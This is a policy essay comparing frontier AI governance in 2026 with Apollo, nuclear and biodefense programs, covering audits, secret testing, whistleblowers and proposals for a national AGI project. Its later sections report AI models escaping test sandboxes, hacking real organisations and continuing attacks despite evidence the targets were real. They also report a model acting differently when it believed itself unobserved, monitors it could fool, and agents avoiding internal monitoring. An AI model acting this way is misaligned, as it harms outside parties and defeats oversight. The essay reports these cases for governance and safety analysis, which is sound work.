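Political donations give critics another reason to doubt the administration's independence. Some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These donations do not show that the money influenced the accord. Trump has said he may set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, which could be more independent if its members had legal powers and their own budget.

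### Government tests with unpublished rules

The government also tests some models before companies release them. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for this (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The main concern is hacking. Agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency are to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft asked companies to submit models 90 days in advance, but the final order cut this to 30 days.

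The law firm Skadden advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Because training is already over by then, a test may come too late for major changes to a model, but a company could still add safeguards or postpone the release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) also suggests that the voluntary system could become the basis for stricter federal oversight.

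The administration finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Large companies have read them, but most open-source developers, who let others download their models, had no chance to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the rules published.

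Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It is unclear which models the arrangement covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments for testing. If Conner is right, companies may feel unable to refuse a formally voluntary test. That would give the government influence over releases without the public rules and right of appeal that usually come with a license.

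Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact hacking tests could help companies train models to pass them or show criminals which abilities to look for. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who must take part, who makes the decision and what happens after a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

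### The Pentagon as a customer

The Defense Department can influence companies more directly because it pays them. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The department's January 2026 AI strategy favored models without company limits on lawful military use. Anthropic refused to drop two such limits, which barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no plans for unlawful uses, and that a supplier should not decide how the military may use a product within the law.

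On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within a day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

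The department had a fair point about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. But Anthropic knew more about how its model might fail. The dispute also shows how competition can weaken a supplier's objection, because an engineer or company that objects to a use of AI may lose the work to someone else. NASA could not easily replace North American Aviation after the Apollo fire, but the Pentagon had several other AI companies to choose from.

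### Legal duties in the states and Europe

American states have gone further than the federal government in imposing safety requirements on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require an outside audit.

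New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, a small sum for companies of that size, so the publicity may worry them more.

Illinois has the strictest rule on outside review. Its SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, a year after the companies are supposed to have auditors working under the White House Accord. The accord could give auditors useful practice, but if a company lets its pledge lapse, Illinois cannot require an audit until 2028.

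The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires companies offering the most capable models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, also asks for independent evaluators in many cases. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

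For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 3 percent fine would be $300 million, 300 times New York's maximum for a first violation. But the Commission has little experience using these powers, and the law applies most clearly to models that companies offer in Europe. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers companies' internal testing.

### China

In China, too, companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba build the leading models, while the state sets broad targets. A 2017 government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In Ergas's terms, the plan is closer to diffusion than to a mission, because it focuses on spreading a technology through the economy.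 The deadlines put pressure on ministries and local officials to get people using AI, which could encourage those officials to overlook problems.

China's regulators can intervene earlier than those in most American states. Under interim rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules emphasize political content, and they exempt research and products that the public in China cannot use. Regulators therefore have considerable control over chatbots but less over a dangerous model that stays inside a company. Outsiders have few ways to find out whether the authorities overlooked a hazard for political reasons.

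### Who can stop the work

The table compares these arrangements on the features that distinguished earlier programs.

| Arrangement | Goal | Deadline | Control | Secrecy | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Double scientific productivity | Within a decade | Energy Department, with many separate teams | Mixed | The department, Congress |
| White House Accord | Safety checks inside six companies | December 2026 and January 2027 | Each company | Audits may stay private | The companies |
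| US model testing | Find dangerous cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before release | Agencies set the tests, companies volunteer | High | Formally, only the companies |
| US military contracts | AI for military use | Varies | The department over use, companies over training | High | Either side can refuse a contract |
| US state laws | Disclosure and incident reports | None for building models | Companies, with duties to the state | Frameworks public, incident reports less so | States can seek fines |
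| EU AI Act | Limit serious risks from models | None for building models | Companies, under the Commission | Mixed | The Commission can restrict sales |
| Chinese policy | Lead in AI and spread its use | 2027 and 2030 | Companies, under state targets and rules | Mixed | Regulators can suspend public services |

None of these arrangements is much like Apollo, since most deadlines concern paperwork or adoption and the pressure to finish a new model comes mainly from competition between companies. The European and Chinese regulators can keep a product from the public, but no outsider in the table has clear authority to halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. ITER's regulator, by contrast, can forbid a step before it becomes irreversible. This lack of authority over training matters because AI systems can do harm before release, as they did in 2026 when several broke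 into other organizations' computers during tests.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

If outsiders see little of a company's work before release, they depend heavily on its staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

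The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

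Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can raise a legitimate concern and still share something the company is entitled to protect. To judge, outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules, but so far they have mainly the two sides' statements. At Hanford, a federal board could take sworn testimony after an engineer lost his post, but no board with similar powers oversees AI companies.

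Outside review at OpenAI continued after the dismissals. On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which reported several ways that an AI agent could avoid the company's monitoring. But METR had done this work with OpenAI's permission. If staff become afraid to speak to evaluators, the evaluators may uncover fewer problems in later reviews.

### Legal protection for AI staff

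California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and keep the person who made the report informed about the company's response.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department may not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law might not protect a safety researcher who gave information to METR.

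Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government. Federal law protects employees of defense contractors who tell Congress, inspectors general and other officials about certain dangers to public safety. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act. But some hazards that worry AI researchers may not violate any law yet. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report dangers to public safety even when no law has been broken.

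### A delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their designers intend). Smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

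Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. NASA, by contrast, paused Apollo for well over a year only after three men had died. Anthropic has shown that a company in intense competition can pause before an accident, but no outsider required the delay, and none can extend it if the work is unfinished in January.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors have not stopped.

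The estimate measures only how much time the world gains, but a delay can have other benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a security flaw that would have let someone steal the model, the delay could be worth far more than the three days forecasters estimated. If it finds nothing to fix, the benefit may be close to their estimate. Outsiders could better judge the delay's value if Anthropic published what it changed before training began and let an evaluator check the results.

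## Should a state lead frontier AI development? The arguments and the record

Some people want the US government to take charge of building AI, as well as testing, buying and regulating it. Their goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people. Opponents think a government project would start an arms race or give too much power to whoever ran it. Both sides cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project, but often oversimplify their history.

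### The case for a national project

The best-known argument is a forecast. In *The Project*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Officials in Washington would become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI had hacked critical systems on its own. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars.

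By December 2026 a small part of the forecast had come true. AI models had broken into real companies' computers, and the president had signed an accord with the leading developers. But the companies had not merged, the accord was voluntary, and the government's Genesis Mission was funding hundreds of separate science projects. The rest of the forecast could still come true by 2028, though so far officials have asked companies to hire auditors and have not tried to take over their work.

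Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for a government project was that no private company could protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from an all-out Chinese effort to steal them. He also argued that a chief executive should not control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies might all rush past safety problems. A single project with a clear lead could use some of its lead time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner was not confident that the government would be competent. He recalled that its first uranium committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 and later spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was possible.

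In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A January 2025 memo to the president, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, called for several such programs in parallel, including a computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general. Its recommendations cover theft, export controls and ways to attack hostile AI systems, but do not include an independent body to check whether the American systems are safe. The same people would presumably be responsible for both speed and safety, as in the space shuttle program.

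*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI will come under government control, as nuclear and space technology did, at least for national security uses. But the government created the nuclear program itself, while companies built frontier AI. A state can also control how its military uses a technology without building that technology.

### A central project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralize the work, only on how to make a central project less dangerous. The paper proposes seven features:

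- regular reports from technical teams to leaders, with extra reports when computing power grows by a set amount or a model shows a listed dangerous ability
- limits beyond which work must stop, and emergency pauses that either staff or leaders can start
- a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to refuse permission to train a new model
- internal auditors, and a team that estimates risks separately from the people managing them
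- a division that follows rivals' progress and plans for diplomatic crises
- research on how to verify an international agreement limiting AI
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research

The board would have the power to refuse permission, which the federal safety board for nuclear weapons sites has never had. It would also need protection from that board's troubles. If the president were responsible for appointing its members but left the seats empty, there might be nobody to refuse permission.

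### Sharing the project with allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together with companies, starting with a pilot project and expanding it gradually. Belfield would also add national rules that might eventually require approval for the largest training runs, an international agency to monitor the rules, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that comply. Belfield thinks other countries would find such a partnership more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by one company or one state.

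The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous data centers full of scarce chips, which governments can find and count. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to train such models with far less computing power, or spread the work over many sites.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a more detailed version in its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan draws on Intelsat, which countries set up to run communications satellites together. Nine countries would found the project and contract the work out to companies. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so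 the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

Every founding government could also switch off the project's data centers, mainly in case the United States tried to seize them. The same note recommends training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. AGI would therefore arrive sooner, which the note describes as an acceptable trade-off for more control over when to stop.

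A project open to the whole world might reduce racing further. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a project would require cooperation that may be unprecedented, and that it could become powerful relative to any single member. ITER's seven members took more than a year to replace a director-general, so a larger council might be too slow in an emergency unless any member could stop the work on its own.

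### The case against a race

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four possible futures. They rate a US national project as high risk for war, lasting authoritarian rule, and people losing control of AI. Its one clear advantage is a low risk of misuse, because fewer people would have access to the technology. They rate light regulation of private companies as high risk for both misuse and loss of control. They prefer to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI everywhere, and then use it.

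These ratings are judgments that follow largely from the belief that people will lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it soon. Someone who thinks such a loss of control is unlikely could accept most of Barnett and Scher's reasoning about governments and still reject a worldwide halt.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a case that depends less on that belief. It argues that the United States might lose the race, or the race might lead to war, even if AI stays under human control. Governments can count one another's missiles but cannot reliably measure one another's AI. Each side might therefore think it is ahead and could win a conflict, or fear that it is about to fall behind for good.

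Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Special Competitive Studies Project disagreed, citing two Beijing institutes that openly aim for AGI. But an institute with that goal is much less than a crash program, and China's published plans emphasize getting people to use AI. The public evidence favors Rendall and colleagues, although it might look the same if China had a secret program.

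Americans have misjudged such races before. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 not to make a full effort. In the late 1950s US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. A secret estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. US officials have also underestimated a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than they had predicted. These mistakes are a good reason to find out what China is doing before starting a project to beat it.

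### Apollo and the genome as models

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that an AGI program should follow the model of Apollo because a secret military project would frighten the public and provoke China. It calls for AI education, help for small businesses, research on methods that companies neglect, more power plants, and safety research.

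The list is sensible, but it describes a broad program, whereas Apollo had one goal and a deadline. Chessen and Martell praise Apollo's openness without mentioning the 1967 fire or the critical report on the main contractor that NASA kept from Congress. An AGI program could also publicize its milestones while hiding its worst management problems.

A 2026 forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, does discuss the fire. It proposes that an independent body should be able to halt AI development and that outside evaluators should get at least 60 working days with each frontier model. Both ideas deserve consideration, but the post exaggerates NASA's caution when it says "No step was skipped". NASA dropped the stage-by-stage tests of the Saturn V, and it sent Apollo 8 to the Moon before the lander was ready. It also kept the power to halt flights for itself.

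Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, prefers the Human Genome Project as a precedent. She wants international rules for releasing AI models, public money for an open model that civic groups could use, and spending on ethics research. She concedes that AI has no neat endpoint like a finished genome. A more serious difficulty is that publishing human DNA sequences created little physical danger, while nobody can withdraw a dangerous AI model once its weights are public. The genome project's ethics researchers also had no power to stop the sequencing. Open data and funded ethics research would be much better suited to a model that translates public records than to one that can break into computers.

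### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of a single project with several. Merging the Western projects would remove some pressure to cut corners, but teams inside a single project might still compete, and regulation could slow a race between companies without a merger. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research.

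A state-led project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China, and a longer lead would leave more time to pause. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and combining everyone's chips would add three months. If China responded with its own project and gained four months, the lead would shrink to five months. American leaders might also find a pause politically harder after telling the public that they had to beat China.

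The effect on theft is similarly uncertain, because one project would have fewer systems to defend but would attract more determined attacks. The government could also help several companies protect themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that government cybersecurity agencies test companies' defenses against sophisticated attacks and share intelligence with them. Aschenbrenner's best argument for centralizing therefore supports government help, which may or may not require a government project.

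Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing frontier AI development would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power and make a coup easier. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many people in the field estimate. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome, so they worry much less about preserving competition between AI companies.

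Centralization may not be inevitable either. Training costs could rise until only a few developers can afford them, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both profit. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests, for example, that several companies could build AI while a central body approved each large increase in capability.

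### Who can delay the work

The record of earlier programs strongly supports giving the power to stop work to someone who does not have to meet the program's goals. The French nuclear regulator kept ITER from welding its vessel, and the CDC shut the Army's main biodefense laboratory. NASA's advisory panel could only advise, and the agency took about two years to act on the panel's warnings about Artemis III.

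Aschenbrenner would leave decisions about whether to delay for safety to a government chain of command. He imagines its leaders considering a three-month delay because safety tests look ambiguous, then learning that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The leaders of a project created to win a race would find it hard to choose the delay. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is meant for this situation, since its members would judge risk without being responsible for winning. Belfield would give the power to delay to national regulators, and the 2026 Forethought proposal would let any founding government use it.

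Part of the disagreement is about whether stopping is dangerous. A junior sailor can call off a carrier landing because sending the aircraft around again is nearly always safe. Developers can likewise save a partly trained model and resume later, so pausing creates no physical hazard. But people who believe a rival is months behind think a pause creates a military risk. An agreement that both countries could verify would reduce that fear, so Hastings-Woodhouse's research on verification may improve safety as much as the board would.

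### Who owns the safety requirements

The US Navy's SUBSAFE program suggests that the person who wants an exception should not be the one who grants it. Naval Reactors manages without that separation, but it has a mature technology and staff with decades of experience, which a new AI project would lack.

A weakness of the present system is that the companies largely write their own requirements and decide whether they have met them. Anthropic, for example, sets a threshold meant to give early warning that AI has begun to speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the threshold, calling it plausible that the models had already crossed it. If there had been a separate technical authority, it would have decided how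 to respond, instead of Anthropic.

State leadership would not automatically create such an authority. The military cluster that the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed has no obvious place for one, while Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate risks from those who manage them. Under the 2026 Forethought plan, member governments would vote on the basic instructions for how models should behave. Governments would then set a key requirement instead of the developer, but they would also want a return on their investment.

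### Whether objectors can reach someone with power

Szilard's petition went through official channels and never reached President Truman. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, engineers' written dissents go to a director who has to decide on them. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a similar process for an AI project. The project would have to record and resolve objections, and objectors could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Staff would also have legal protection for disclosures they reasonably believed would make a catastrophe less likely.

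A government can deliver a message quickly when everyone recognizes it as urgent. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, that cut the time needed to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. But a faster network would not have sped up Szilard's petition, which took two weeks to reach the secretary of war's office because the officials handling it disliked what it said.

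The security measures that Aschenbrenner wants would make dissent riskier. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in a secure facility and have less freedom to leave. If there were only one project, someone who lost a security clearance might also lose any chance to work on frontier AI, as Oppenheimer lost access to nuclear weapons work. With several projects, a dismissed researcher could join a competitor, whose experts could judge whether the objection was sound. But this advantage is limited. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 feared that colleagues would stop speaking openly, even in an industry with several employers.

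### Whether outsiders can see enough

Outside reviewers have failed when managers chose what to show them, as at the National Ignition Facility. AI companies now give some outsiders much better access, but the companies still control what the public learns.

In May, METR (2026) publicly criticized Anthropic, finding that a company report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report. METR got far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying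 that the information could help other developers.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and state how much they relied on redacted evidence. This arrangement is much better than the review at the National Ignition Facility, where officials edited the draft. But readers have to trust METR on the most important points, and METR depends on Anthropic to invite it back.

A single government project would have no domestic competitors to keep commercial secrets from, but it would probably classify the same information instead. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's leading officials. Confirmation hearings would let senators question those officials once but would not let anyone inspect a model, so Congress would still need reviewers with security clearances and a legal right to information.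 The nuclear weapons safety board has such a right but was struggling to use it in 2026.

### A capsule and a simulation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations' systems.

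Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target's computers. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration unknown to Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, 15 outside systems ran it, and the model got into a security company's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

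NASA made a similar mistake when it did not class the 1967 "plugs-out" test as hazardous.

| | Apollo test, 1967 | Anthropic's tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why it seemed safe | The rocket held no fuel | The targets were fictional and the network supposedly closed |
| What people relied on | No source of a spark | No connection to the internet |
| Missing precautions | Rescue team, fire procedure, quick-opening hatch | A check of every connection, live monitoring, the usual safeguards against misuse |
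| Discovery | Within seconds | Months later, after another company's disclosure |
| Who was harmed | Three astronauts | Outside organizations |
| Response | No crewed flight for more than 20 months | All cybersecurity tests stopped the day the problem appeared |

In both cases people classified a test by what it was supposed to contain and left out precautions that would have mattered only if their main assumption was wrong. Anthropic wrote that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". NASA's staff could have said the same about an unfueled rocket. A better rule would be to ask what could happen if the main assumption fails, and to prepare for that.

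Earlier success was also misleading in both cases. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. If each run had independently carried that risk, a tester would have had about a 65 percent chance of completing 10,000 runs without an incident. Anthropic was in a worse position than NASA because nobody noticed the accidents when they happened. The first two affected organizations it reached had not noticed either.

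In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "biased reasoning" and recklessness. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

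The comparison omits important differences. Anthropic reported no injuries, and its accounts do not show that competition or a deadline hurried the tests. Those accounts come from the company itself, although it signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate. The models had also received false information about where they were, which could affect their behavior in a way that has no equivalent for oxygen in a capsule.

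These incidents also don't show that a government would have tested more safely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there too. Anthropic looked for its own incidents because a competitor had published an embarrassing one, a benefit of public reporting that a secret national project might lack.

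### Where AI differs from the earlier programs

NASA employed many engineers who could check a contractor's work, and the Navy trains its reactor specialists throughout their careers. Most of the people who understand frontier AI work for the companies that build it. A government project would have to hire them or rely on them as contractors, and a safety board would need other, equally skilled people with no stake in the result. Officials know more about espionage and military threats, so cooperation on security is easier to arrange than independent judgment about whether a model is safe.

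Models are also easy to copy. If the French regulator stops ITER, nobody can take the reactor and finish it elsewhere, but a thief who copies a model's weights can keep using them after the developer has paused. Biodefense is a closer comparison, since a stolen germ can multiply, but a model can be copied in moments without a laboratory. The power to delay a project is therefore much less useful without good security, as Aschenbrenner emphasizes.

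Warning signs may be harder to recognize in frontier AI than they were in the Shuttle program, where engineers could examine scorched O-rings and still disagreed about what the damage meant. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly its models might behave in a misconfigured test. When it later rebuilt such a test as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about what the newer models would do in the real world, despite this apparent progress, because they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

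An AI system can affect the people and tools that examine it, and this is the hardest difference to plan for. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed that model's attack because it relied on the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. According to the forum post on Apollo, Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing that same model.

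Bradken's false steel records misled the Navy. Unlike steel, an AI model could help produce the records used to judge it. A technical authority for AI, whether it worked for a government or oversaw companies, would therefore need evidence produced without the model's involvement. It would need independent records of the model's actions as well as its statements, and people or tools that do not depend on the model would have to check the test software.
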